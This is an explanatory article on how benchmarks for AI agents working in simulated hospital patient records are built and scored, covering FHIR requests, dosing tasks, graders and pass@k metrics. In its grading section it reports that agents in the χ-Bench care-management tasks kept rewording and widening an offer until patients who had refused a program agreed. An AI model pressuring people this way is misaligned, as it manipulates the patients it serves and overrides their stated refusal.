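# Testing AI agents that work in patient records: how clinical agent benchmarks are built and what their scores say about hospital use

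## What a clinical agent does and why exam questions do not test it

A clinical agent is a language model that works inside a hospital's patient records. It can look up a laboratory result, calculate a dose from it and enter the order, whereas a chatbot answers in text. Researchers test these agents in simulated record systems, working copies of hospital software that hold de-identified or invented patients, so a wrong order harms nobody. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly. A hospital considering an agent has to judge how well that score predicts performance on its own wards, where the patients, software and staff differ from those in the test. This is hard to judge largely because of mundane details of how records work and how agents use them.

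### Records, requests and codes

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital version of a patient's paper chart. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, lists the usual contents: diagnoses and past illnesses, medications, allergies, progress notes, vital signs, test results and radiology images, along with insurance and billing details. Clinicians and other authorized staff write in the record and read from it, often at several organizations, so one chart can combine entries from a family doctor, an emergency department, a pharmacy and an outside laboratory. (An electronic medical record, or EMR, is strictly the narrower record of a single practice, though many authors use the two terms for the same thing.)

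Physicians also carry out nearly all the steps of a patient's workup in the EHR, where they order blood tests and scans, request procedures and prescribe drugs (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*). Much of this work is clerical, which is one reason for the interest in agents. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks for agents in a simulated record system, cites a time-and-motion study in which physicians spent only about 27 percent of their time on direct clinical care.

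Other programs reach the record through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the major commercial vendors of record software support. FHIR breaks a chart into small typed entries called resources. *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test of agents in simulated records, uses the common ones: an Observation holds a lab result or a vital sign, a Condition a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest a drug order, and a ServiceRequest an order for a test or a referral. A program that wants a patient's potassium results sends a read request like this one, where "[base]" stands for the server's address:

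```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=S1876702&code=2823-3
```

GET marks the request as a read. The rest narrows the search to one patient and one code, here the code for potassium in the blood. The server returns a list of all matching entries. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, counts a search with no matches as successful, so an agent that searches under the wrong code will usually get an empty list and no error, the same result as for a patient who has never had the test. Long lists may arrive in pages, and an agent that stops at the first page can miss results.

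A write request creates something new. In plain form, without the punctuation that a real one needs, an order for potassium tablets looks like this:

```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest
     patient:  S1876702
     drug:     40032-917-01  (replacement potassium)
     dose:     30 mEq, by mouth
```

If the server accepts the order, it stores the entry and returns a "created" status with the entry's identifier. It returns an error if the data are malformed, and a different error if the order breaks one of the hospital's rules. An order can pass both checks and still be wrong. The server accepts a well-formed order for three times the right dose, or for the wrong patient, unless the hospital has written a rule that catches it.

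The long numbers in these requests come from shared code systems, which exist because "potassium" in free text is too vague for a pharmacy or a laboratory to act on. The tasks in *MedAgentBench* include an example of each kind that an order commonly needs:

| Item | Code system | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin A1c test (average blood sugar over recent months) | LOINC, for tests and measurements | 4548-4 |
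| Referral to orthopedic surgery | SNOMED, a general vocabulary of clinical terms | 306181000000106 |
| Replacement potassium | NDC, the US National Drug Code | 40032-917-01 |

Other coding systems include ICD for diagnoses and RxNorm for drugs. The agent that Ferber and colleagues built has to comply with six systems at once. Hospitals also use their own names. In one example run from Jiang and colleagues, the agent finds a patient's hemoglobin A1c by searching for the local label "A1C", but it needs the LOINC code to order a new test. In their tasks, Jiang and colleagues give the agent the relevant codes and labels with the instruction, in background text that they expect a hospital's EHR administrators to maintain. Without that text, an agent would have to find the codes itself.

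### The agent loop

An agent receives an instruction, sends a request to outside software (a tool call), uses the result to choose its next call, and repeats this until it declares the task finished. In *MedAgentBench*'s potassium tasks, for example, the agent is told to check a patient's latest potassium and, if it is low, to order 10 milliequivalents (mEq, the usual unit for potassium doses) of replacement potassium for every 0.1 by which the result falls short of 3.5. Suppose the read request returns several values and the newest is 3.2. The shortfall is 0.3, so the dose is 30 mEq, and the agent sends the write request shown above and finishes. If the newest value were 3.6, the agent should finish without ordering anything.

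No single step is hard, but the agent has to pick the newest value from the list rather than the first, get the arithmetic right, put the drug's code in the right place, and end the task in the format the surrounding software expects. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, each model reply must contain only a read request, a write request, or a finish command with the answers, and a run can last at most eight rounds.

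Rules of this kind belong to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, context, checks and permissions. The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into requests, sends them, and passes the results back to the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Two hospitals using the same model with different harnesses could have agents of quite different reliability.

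Researchers divide the work into query tasks, which only require reading data, and action tasks, which require writing to the record. Finding a patient's average blood glucose over the last 24 hours is a query task. Recording a blood pressure, ordering a test and referring a patient to a surgeon are action tasks. The distinction matters because a person receives the answer to a query and may notice if it looks odd, whereas a wrong order goes into the chart and then to a pharmacy or a nurse, unless somebody has to sign it first.

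Jiang and colleagues use pneumonia caught outside the hospital to illustrate the difference between knowing medicine and doing this kind of work. A model asked "how do you treat this in an inpatient?" can answer from published guidelines. An agent told to prepare treatment for one named patient needs the same guidelines, but it must also collect the data for a risk score that indicates how sick the patient is and look for signs that the cause might be *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that many first-choice antibiotics do not kill. It must check allergies, current drugs and earlier culture results, and consult the hospital's antibiogram, a table of which antibiotics still work against local bacteria. It then queues the antibiotic orders for a physician to review and sign. If a penicillin allergy is mentioned only in a note from an earlier admission, and the agent never opens that note, the order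 may be dangerous however well the model knows the guidelines.

In *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Jonathan Chen, the senior researcher on *MedAgentBench*, says, "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things."

### The limits of exam questions

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks together with a scoring procedure. For years, the best-known benchmark for medical language models was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a few answers, one of which is correct. The test is inexpensive to run and easy to mark.

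For a while, MedQA separated models well. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review article, reports that BioMedLM, a model trained on biomedical papers, scored 50.3 percent in December 2022 and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 percent in June 2023, after which GPT-4 passed 90 percent. The best models now score close to the maximum. On the April 2026 *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, OpenAI's o1 led with 96.52 percent, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, GPT 5.1 followed about eleven months later, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026. Both newer models are much more capable than o1, so a test that ranks them below it no longer measures what improved in between. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

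Harder questions would solve saturation, but they would keep the structure that *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) describes: a fixed input, a single response, and a reference answer to compare it with. Whoever writes such a question does most of an agent's job before the model starts. For a pneumonia question, the writer picks out the fever, the oxygen level and the allergy, and leaves out the hundreds of irrelevant entries a real chart would contain. An agent working in a real chart sees only the entries it requests, so it has to find the relevant ones itself.

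Exam questions also do not test whether an agent can carry out a decision. A candidate can tick the right antibiotic without choosing a dose form, finding the drug's code or attaching the order to the correct patient. Choosing among a handful of printed answers is not much like choosing in a record system. Ferber and colleagues' agent, for example, has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options between them.

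Exams also never test when to stop gathering information. Ferber and colleagues describe clinical decisions as a cycle in which physicians gather information and reason over it until they feel confident enough to start treatment. An agent can order too many tests or settle on a diagnosis too early, but an exam candidate can't, because the question fixes the amount of information. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues list premature conclusions and unnecessary tool use among the failures that checking only the final answer misses. AgentClinic, a simulated clinic in which the model has to request each finding, grew out of a similar complaint about exams.

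Exam scores do carry some information about clinical performance. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on MedQA and similar question sets. The rank correlation was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, so the exam ranking accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the clinical ranking (0.59 squared is about 0.35). A model that does badly on exams is probably a poor choice for a hospital. But a correlation across 85 models of very mixed quality offers little help in choosing among the few at the top, whose exam scores are nearly identical. Stanford HAI has compared judging clinical readiness by exams to judging a driver by the written test on traffic rules. The comparison seems about right, and it also suggests that exams are still worth giving.

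Further evidence comes from tests based on everyday clinical work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) puts models at about 99 percent on exams like MedQA, and evaluates nine models on 37 benchmarks covering the range of hospital work. On a scale from 0 to 1, most did best at writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85) and communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89), and worst at administration and workflow (0.53 to 0.63), which includes scheduling and billing codes. They also struggled to calculate medical values from notes and to write database queries. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would presumably score higher. The unevenness is the more lasting finding, because calculation and structured queries are a large part of what an agent in a record system does.

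The problem went unnoticed for so long because only 5 percent of evaluations of language models in healthcare used real patient records, according to a figure cited in the same paper. Even tests that aim at practice often start from tidied material. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 39 benchmarks, classes DiagnosisArena as a test of practice, but DiagnosisArena's 1,113 cases come from reports in ten medical journals, for which a physician has already read and condensed the chart. Stanford Medicine (2026), introducing a report on the state of clinical AI, notes more broadly that many claims of "physician-level" performance rest on narrow benchmarks that leave out the incomplete information and complicated workflow of everyday care.

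### What a success rate counts

Benchmarks built on simulated record systems are meant to test the work that exam questions leave out. They consist of tasks, which Anthropic defines as single tests with defined inputs and success criteria. Here, a task has one instruction, one patient, and a rule for what counts as done. The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that the agent completes. Jiang and colleagues give the agent a single attempt at each task, a measure called pass@1, because, they argue, even one incorrect action in a hospital can have significant consequences.

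An agent that completes 270 of 300 tasks has a success rate of 90 percent. Every task counts equally, so misreporting a magnesium level lowers the rate as much as ordering potassium for the wrong patient. The rate also depends on the test's harness, its set of charts, and the codes its designers supplied in advance, and a hospital has its own versions of all three. A hospital needs to know which 30 tasks the agent failed, whether a clinician would have caught those failures, and how many of the 270 successes would have happened in its own record system.

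## How a simulated record system is built and used

Success in a test is weak evidence for a hospital unless the test's record system behaves somewhat like the hospital's own. Two test environments from Stanford, MedAgentBench (2025) and PhysicianBench (May 2026), run on HAPI FHIR, open-source server software that stores charts as FHIR resources and handles read and write requests. MedAgentBench puts 100 patients on one server and sets short tasks. PhysicianBench gives each task a private copy of one patient's chart and lets the agent work on it for much longer. The two differ most in what happens to an order after the agent sends it.

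### A hundred charts on one server

Jiang and colleagues built MedAgentBench from the records of 100 real patients in STARR, Stanford's de-identified research warehouse. They extracted lab results, vital signs, diagnoses, procedure orders and medication orders from November 2018 onward. The patients are 58 years old on average, and their charts contain 785,207 entries, almost 8,000 per person. Nearly three quarters of the entries are lab results and vital signs, and only 21,991 are medication orders. The extract contains no clinical notes, so the danger described earlier, a penicillin allergy recorded only in an old note, can't arise.

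The names and record numbers are invented. The warehouse also shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so the time between blood tests stays correct. Without this, a task such as averaging the last 24 hours of glucose readings would make no sense.

The agent reaches the charts through nine functions. Six search for patients, lab results, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and medication orders. The other three create a vital sign record, a medication order or a service request. In the original version, the model writes each request as a web address with parameters, and small syntax errors can make it fail. *MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) replaced these written requests with tools whose fields the model fills in, and added a calculator.

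### One potassium task from start to finish

The potassium task has one part that the earlier sketch left out. If the agent orders replacement potassium, it must also order a new blood test for 8 am the next day, to see whether the dose worked. In condensed form, the agent starts with this:

```
Task:       Look up the newest potassium for S1876702.
            If it is low, order a replacement dose, plus a
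            repeat blood test for 8 am tomorrow.
```

Supplied:   today's date          13 November 2023
            label for results     K
            code for a new test   2823-3        (LOINC)
            code for the drug     40032-917-01  (NDC)
            dosing rule           10 mEq by mouth for each
                                  0.1 below 3.5
```

The agent's opening move is a read request. It searches under the local label, K.

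```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=S1876702&code=K
```

Suppose the server returns three results, here without the surrounding data:

```
2023-11-12  05:10    3.6 mmol/L
2023-11-13  04:55    3.2 mmol/L
2023-11-11  05:02    3.9 mmol/L
```

The newest result, 3.2, is in the middle of the list. One millimole of potassium equals one milliequivalent, so the units match the rule. The rule gives (3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq. An agent that took the top line would read 3.6 and order nothing.

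Two write requests follow, one for the drug and one for the blood test, and then the finish command with the value that the agent found:

```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest
     patient: S1876702    drug: 40032-917-01
     dose:    30 mEq, by mouth

POST [base]/ServiceRequest
     patient: S1876702    test: 2823-3
     when:    2023-11-14  08:00

FINISH([3.2])
```

That takes four of the eight allowed rounds. The prompt included all the medical decisions (what counts as low, which drug, how much, and by what route).

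The wording can still be misread. In one run that Chen and colleagues show, the agent planned to order the follow-up blood test whether or not the potassium was low, because it read the test as a separate instruction. They concede that a human might misread it the same way. For another patient, whose latest potassium was 4.1, the correct response was to order neither the drug nor the test.

Two of MedAgentBench's ten task types involve a drug, potassium in one and magnesium in the other, and each type covers 30 patients. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports that only three of the benchmark's 300 tasks require a medication order. In the other 57 potassium and magnesium tasks, the agent should not order the drug. To study dosing errors, Ghafouri had to write 15 extra tasks for patients whose levels were low. MedAgentBench therefore tests whether an agent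 withholds unneeded drugs far more than it tests dosing, and its three medication orders give a hospital little evidence of whether an agent doses correctly.

The dosing rule is also simpler than a hospital's. Houston Methodist's *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), a protocol from a Texas hospital system, uses bands:

| Latest potassium | Rule in MedAgentBench | Houston Methodist |
|---|---|---|
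| 3.4 | 10 mEq | 20 mEq |
| 3.2 | 30 mEq | 40 mEq |
| 3.0 | 50 mEq | 40 mEq |
| 2.8 | 70 mEq | 40 mEq, and contact a physician or nurse practitioner |

The Houston protocol applies only if the patient has recent lab results and a creatinine below 1.5, and every order needs a cosignature. Creatinine is a marker of kidney function, which matters because the kidneys clear potassium from the body. The benchmark's rule uses only the potassium value, so a patient with failing kidneys and a potassium level of 2.8 would get 70 mEq. The Houston protocol is for outpatients, and a ward with heart monitors may reasonably dose differently.

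That variation makes such a task hard to write. *Don't stop the heart*, an analysis of language models and potassium dosing, argues that a single rule does not reflect the complexity or danger of the decision, since small errors can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Its clinician panel wrote 20 cases and a set of dosing principles, which 54 outside clinicians then reviewed. The reviewers agreed with the recommended management in only 66.8 percent of the cases evaluated. When clinicians disagree this much, the simplest way to get the one correct answer a benchmark needs is to put the rule in the prompt. In the same analysis, providing the panel's principles raised the average accuracy of GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, from 45 to 65 percent.

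### Orders that the server never receives

In MedAgentBench, the two POST requests above never reach the server, because Jiang and colleagues built the harness to forward only read requests. When the agent sends a write request, the harness checks that the data are valid JSON, the text format that FHIR requests use, and replies that the order succeeded. The grader later takes the order from the run log.

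The simulated system does not store orders because a stored order would stay in the chart, and the next model to attempt the task would start with a patient who had already been treated. Restarting the server from a clean copy would fix this, but it takes about 90 seconds. Doing that before each of the 300 tasks would add seven and a half hours to every model's evaluation if the tasks run one after another. The paper discloses the shortcut, which seems reasonable for a test of simple orders but has drawbacks.

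An agent in MedAgentBench receives a success message even when the server would reject its order. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran two small open-weight models through 1,000 attempts at the benchmark's tasks. The agents sent 189 service requests, but none were in the server's store afterwards. In some runs, the agent had posted its order to the server's general address instead of the one for service requests. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses, the server created it at the specific address and rejected it at the general one with a "400 Bad Request" error.

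The shortcut does not appear to have inflated scores, since none of the 251 runs that passed had sent an order to an address that the server would refuse. If anything, it may have lowered some agents' scores, because an agent that received the real error could have corrected the address and tried again. Wrong addresses should also be rarer in newer setups, because current models are far stronger than the two tested and agents using Chen and colleagues' tools no longer write addresses by hand.

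The agent also cannot check its own work. If a careful agent in MedAgentBench placed the potassium order and then searched the patient's medication orders to confirm it, the search would not return the new order, and the agent could reasonably conclude that it should order again.

The least obvious drawback is that a task can reward an order that would not work. Among the 300 new tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote for the same environment, one type asks the agent to find duplicate orders for heparin, a blood thinner, and discontinue the older one. The benchmark's convention is to do this by posting a new order for the same drug with the status "canceled", which their agent failed to recognize. On an ordinary FHIR server, a POST creates a new entry, so the chart would hold a canceled heparin order alongside two active ones, and the patient could still get a double dose. The agent would have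 to update the existing entry to stop the old order. The flaw would have been obvious if the server had executed the request.

### A fresh chart for every task

*PhysicianBench* avoids the restart problem by packaging each task as a container, a self-contained bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. The container holds a HAPI FHIR server and a database that already contains the one patient's chart, so nothing needs loading when the task starts. The harness starts a new container for each attempt and deletes it after grading, so the agent's writes can take effect without changing the chart for other runs. A medication order becomes an entry in the database, where the agent can find it with a search and the graders can query the server for it.

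Checking the record can also reveal a missing action. In a sample run the team publishes, the agent's written plan mentions a cardiology referral, but the agent never creates one in the chart.

The agent has 14 tools and up to 100 turns. Nine tools search the chart, including clinical notes, social history and earlier service requests, which MedAgentBench either lacks or doesn't let the agent search. Four create medication orders, service requests, appointments and messages. The last writes a file, since most tasks ask for a note or a management plan as well as orders. To order a medication, the agent mainly fills in the patient, drug name, dose and frequency. It doesn't have to look up an NDC code, and MedAgentBench supplies one in the prompt, so neither environment tests whether an agent can find the right code among thousands.

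Putting only one patient's chart in each container also has a drawback, because the agent has little opportunity to order a drug for the wrong person. That mistake is possible in MedAgentBench, which has 100 patients.

### What the agent can and cannot see

The PhysicianBench team describes each task formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The description has seven parts:

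| Symbol | Meaning in PhysicianBench |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the record system: the whole chart, every entry the agent has added and every file it has written |
| A | The possible actions, which are the 14 tool calls |
| T | The rule that gives the next state after an action |
| O | The possible observations: search results, confirmations, file contents |
| Ω | The rule that determines which observation the agent receives |
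| I | The instruction |
| C | The checkpoints, the separately graded steps of the task |

At turn t the system is in some state sₜ. The agent chooses an action aₜ, receives an observation oₜ, and the system moves on to

```
sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)
```

The rule T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A search leaves the state unchanged (sₜ₊₁ = sₜ), while a write changes it. In MedAgentBench, however, every action, including a write, leaves the state unchanged, and every well-formed write returns the same success message.

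The agent chooses aₜ based on the instruction I and the earlier observations o₁ to oₜ₋₁. The choice does not depend directly on sₜ, because the agent never sees the whole chart. The agent can use a fact from the chart only if the instruction mentions it or a search has returned it. An exam question, by contrast, puts everything relevant into I.

In the published sample run, the agent has to decide whether the hormone dose is adequate for a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol. The answer depends largely on whether the fault lies in the glands themselves (primary disease) or elsewhere (secondary). Patients with primary disease often need a second drug, fludrocortisone, which could harm her if her disease is secondary. Her diagnosis list doesn't show which type she has, because it contains only the code E27.40, "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified".

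The agent's first search for diagnoses returned 20 entries, and a wider one returned 47. It then searched for several related codes one by one. A search for E27.4 returned nothing even though E27.40 was in the chart, presumably because the server matches whole codes. A search for the hormone ACTH, which would have helped to distinguish the primary form of the disease from the secondary form, also returned nothing. The correct answer, secondary, was in a note about a phone call from early June. The agent opened that note but still called the disease primary.

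The agent may not receive all the data it requests. The PhysicianBench harness cuts any result longer than 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search by code or date. Chen and colleagues capped the agent's searches at 200 entries while their graders checked against as many as 5,000, and they suspect that some of the agent's apparent errors came from data it never received. Real record systems also return long results in pieces, but a hospital's limits will differ from those in the benchmarks.

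### Where the charts come from and what researchers change

PhysicianBench draws on the same Stanford warehouse as MedAgentBench. The main public alternative is MIMIC, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that covers patients who came through its emergency department or intensive care units. Researchers anywhere can download it after a short course on human-subjects research and a signed data use agreement. All three sources remove direct identifiers such as names, addresses and phone numbers. They differ in how much else they alter:

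| | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Shifted per patient | Shifted | Shifted per patient, into the 22nd century |
| Lab values | No changes reported | Random noise added | As recorded |
| Diagnoses and drugs | No changes reported | Some entries dropped, plausible irrelevant ones added | As recorded |
| Notes | None | Rewritten by a language model | Original text, with blanks in place of identifiers |

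PhysicianBench alters patient charts the most, partly for privacy and partly for difficulty. It adds and deletes diagnoses so that an agent can't guess the point of the task from the problem list. It also adds noise to lab values, within limits meant to preserve their clinical meaning, and physicians check that the values cited in each task's solution match the altered chart. Some of the changes are still noticeable. The adrenal patient has a sodium of 135.1 and a glucose of 113.76, where a hospital laboratory would normally report whole numbers.

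The rewritten notes probably matter more. A model inside Stanford's secure network removed identifying details, then rephrased each note in a different style while keeping the key findings. Real notes contain copied-forward paragraphs, private abbreviations, typing errors and contradictory statements. A language model asked to preserve a note's meaning will tend to clean up these flaws, so the agent reads text that resembles its own output. The published materials don't report how many of the flaws remain, so it is hard to tell whether the rewriting makes the tasks easier.

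The *PhysicianBench* paper refers to real patient records, while the benchmark's website describes a "realistic synthetic" record. Both labels are defensible because the charts began with real patients and were then heavily edited.

MIMIC keeps the original wording of its notes, which makes it the better source for testing how agents handle real clinical prose. Any qualified researcher can also get access to it, so other groups can rebuild a test and check it. But it contains little ordinary outpatient care and few cases like those in PhysicianBench, whose tasks began as questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, often about patients who were at home.

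## How answers and orders are graded

After an agent finishes a task, a grader decides whether it passed. For a simple query, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the agent's answer with the correct one. Orders and written plans are harder to grade because two good clinicians may word a plan differently or choose slightly different doses. Benchmark designers therefore use several kinds of grader, often within one task. Each kind will sometimes pass or fail work that a clinician would have judged differently.

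### Matching an answer

For each type of query task in MedAgentBench, Jiang and colleagues wrote a reference solution that produces the correct answer, which the agent's answer has to match. In one of their examples, the task asks for a patient's last hemoglobin A1c, and the expected answer is 5.4. The agent found the right result but answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%", which was marked wrong because the answer had to be the number alone.

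This is a format error, because a doctor reading the sentence would have been correctly informed. Another task type can produce both format and clinical errors. The agent must report a patient's magnesium level from the last 24 hours, or -1 if the chart has no such result. If there is none, an agent that replies "no recent result" fails despite reading the chart correctly. An agent that reports a value from two days ago also fails, but this is a clinical error because it would mislead the doctor.

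Format errors made up a good part of the early failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models in the original 2025 study, sent invalid requests in 54 percent of cases, often because it wrapped them in code formatting. Such errors can matter in a hospital if another program reads the agent's output. The people who maintain the harness can usually fix them, but they have no similar fix for an agent that picks the wrong result. Jiang and colleagues fixed one kind of format error by having their software remove the wrapping before it reads the reply.

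### Checking an order

For action tasks, Jiang and colleagues wrote rules that check the contents of the agent's write request. For the potassium order in the earlier example, such rules would accept 30 mEq by mouth for patient S1876702 and reject 3 mEq, the wrong drug code or a missing follow-up test. They would also reject 40 mEq, the dose in the Houston Methodist protocol for the same potassium level. The rules enforce the dosing instruction in the prompt, so a rejected dose departs from that instruction but is not necessarily unsafe.

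The code that checks orders in *PhysicianBench* searches the record after the run for an entry with the expected drug name, a dose within an accepted range and the right frequency. It ignores anything dated before the task began, since an old prescription for the same drug would otherwise pass. Because the code checks only for expected orders, an agent that also orders a drug the patient should not have fails the task only if another checkpoint covers that mistake.

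Code can detect that an order is missing but not why. In the sample run on adrenal insufficiency, the agent failed a checkpoint because it did not order a cardiology referral. The paper describes this as a failure to carry out a planned urgent referral. The published plan, however, recommends a referral only "if BP remains poorly controlled after 4-6 weeks". On that reading, the agent chose to wait, and the grader penalized a clinical judgment. That judgment may well have been wrong, since the patient had a fast heart rate and unstable blood pressure, but more reliable ordering would not have fixed it.

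### Reading free text

Much of an agent's work ends up in notes, where the same fact can appear in many forms. *PhysicianBench* handles the simpler cases with what it calls hybrid graders, which combine a program with a language model. One of them checks the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat by giving points for age, sex and certain diagnoses. The program calculates the score from the patient's record, the model finds the score in the agent's note, and the program compares the two. If the correct score is 3, the grader should accept both "CHA₂DS₂-VASc of 3" and "three points", and reject a 2.

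The method relies on the record being complete. If a patient's high blood pressure appears only in a note and not among the coded diagnoses, the program's own score will be a point too low, and an agent that read the note carefully will fail. The extracting model can also report a number that the agent never wrote. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, documentation for a medical imaging benchmark, describes two safeguards. The software discards any number that does not appear in the original answer, and the model may only supply answers that ordinary text matching missed, so it cannot change an answer already found.

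Some questions, such as whether a plan gives good reasons for a dose, can't be graded by extracting a single value. For these, a model grades the text against a written rubric. In *PhysicianBench*, the rubric lists the required elements and their correct values, sets out the steps for checking them, and defines a pass, a partial pass and a fail. The rubric for the adrenal patient's plan requires, among other things, the cause of the disease, the current doses and a follow-up schedule. The agent's plan recommended fludrocortisone, which the rubric rejects.

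*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and a model grader, and an attempt must pass both. The benchmark covers insurance approvals and care management, in which a nurse enrolls patients in support programs and writes care plans. In 337 of 5,886 failed attempts, the agent kept rewording and widening its offer until a patient who had first refused to join a program said yes. A grader has to read the conversation to catch this, because the record would show only that the patient agreed.

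### When every checkpoint must pass

*PhysicianBench* divides its 100 tasks into 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 each, and counts a task as completed only if every checkpoint passes. This is a demanding standard. Suppose an agent passes each checkpoint 90 percent of the time, and that failing one makes it no more likely to fail another. Its chance of completing an average task is then

```
0.9^6.7 ≈ 0.49
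```

or about 49 percent. The same calculation gives 71 percent for an agent that passes each checkpoint 95 percent of the time, and 93 percent for one that passes 99 percent of the time.

Real failures are not independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. In the adrenal run, the agent mistook the form of the disease. That error made its assessment of the treatment wrong, led it to recommend fludrocortisone and carried over into the final document. The agent passed two of six checkpoints. Across the benchmark's two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, errors carried over from earlier steps were the main cause of documentation failures.

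For a given checkpoint score, the task success rate depends on how the failed checkpoints are spread across tasks. An agent that passes 90 percent of 670 checkpoints in 100 tasks fails 67 checkpoints. If each failure falls in a different task, 67 tasks fail and the success rate is 33 percent. If the failures come four to a task, about 17 tasks fail and the success rate is about 83 percent.

Tang and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *MedHarnessBench* when they ran other models on the *PhysicianBench* tasks. In the standard harness, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 78 percent of the intermediate steps and DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 62 percent. But DeepSeek did slightly better on whole tasks, scoring 19 percent against Sonnet's 17 percent on pass@3, a measure explained below. A plausible reason is that Sonnet's failures were spread thinly over many tasks, while DeepSeek's were concentrated in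 fewer.

All-or-nothing scoring is defensible, since a treatment plan with the wrong diagnosis is no use to a patient even if the other five parts are sound. But it fails a plan that omits a monitoring date just as it fails one that prescribes a dangerous drug. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed a reasoning checkpoint, they had usually left out a detail such as a dose or a safety warning, and had rarely reached a flatly wrong conclusion. Readers need the checkpoint results, and preferably the text of the failures, to tell harmless omissions from dangerous ones.

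### One attempt or three

A language model can succeed at a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday, so many evaluations run each task several times and report three measures. If p is the agent's chance of completing a given task in one attempt, then for that task

```
pass@1 = p                  success in a single attempt
pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)^3      at least one success in three attempts
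pass^3 = p^3                success in all three attempts
```

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Pass@3 is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can by running tests. This is rarely possible with a drug order, so pass@1 and pass^3 are more relevant for an agent in a hospital. Pass^3 is the strictest of the three because it requires all three attempts to succeed, but three successes are far too few to rule out a rare harm.

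Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate it from the number of successes, c, in n runs. *PhysicianBench* ran each model three times on all 100 tasks and reports 46.3 percent pass@1, 57.4 percent pass@3 and 28.0 percent pass^3 for GPT-5.5. It does not publish how many tasks the model solved once, twice or three times in its main results, but the three figures are enough to infer the counts:

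| Successes in three runs | Tasks (inferred) | Credit per task, pass@1 | Credit per task, pass@3 | Credit per task, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.667 | 0.963 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.333 | 0.704 | 0 |
| 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **100** | **46.3** | **57.4** | **28.0** |

Pass^3 gives the 28 tasks solved every time. A pass@1 of 46.3 percent means 139 successes in 300 attempts, and those 28 tasks account for 84 of them. The other 55 must come from tasks solved once or twice, and the only split that also produces 57.4 is 21 tasks solved twice and 13 solved once. The same method gives whole numbers for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 18 tasks three times, 12 twice, 17 once and 53 never.

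Luck explains only part of the failures. If every task had the same 46.3 percent chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have solved about 10 tasks in all three attempts and about 85 at least once. It actually solved 28 in all three and 62 at least once, so it reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. The 34 tasks it solved only once or twice are a problem for hospitals, because a trial run on one of them could easily suggest that the agent can do the task.

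The pass@3 scores are calculated with the formula 1 − (1 − c/3)^3, where c is the number of successes in three runs. The paper names a different estimator, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of runs, k is the number of attempts allowed and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three runs and three attempts, that estimator gives a task full credit for any success and otherwise none. GPT-5.5 would then score 62, and the published 57.4 would be impossible because a count of tasks out of 100 must be a whole number. The paper's pass^3 formula, c^3/n^3, doesn't match the published figure either. It would give partial credit for one or two successes and a score of 34.7. The published 28.0 is the number of tasks solved in all three runs. The *PhysicianBench* website gives the same figures and defines pass^3 as that count.

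This does not change the overall picture, but it makes pass@3 scores hard to compare between papers. Tang and Wang say they follow *PhysicianBench* and use the 1 − (1 − p)^3 formula. But all 16 pass@3 scores in their main comparison, which uses the 100 *PhysicianBench* tasks, are whole percentages. The formula would rarely produce that, but counting tasks would. Pass@1 does not have this problem because every method of calculating it gives the same answer.

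### Margins of error

An agent that completes 43 of 75 tasks has a success rate of 57 percent. If those tasks are a random sample of the work in question, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's true success rate is roughly 46 to 68 percent.

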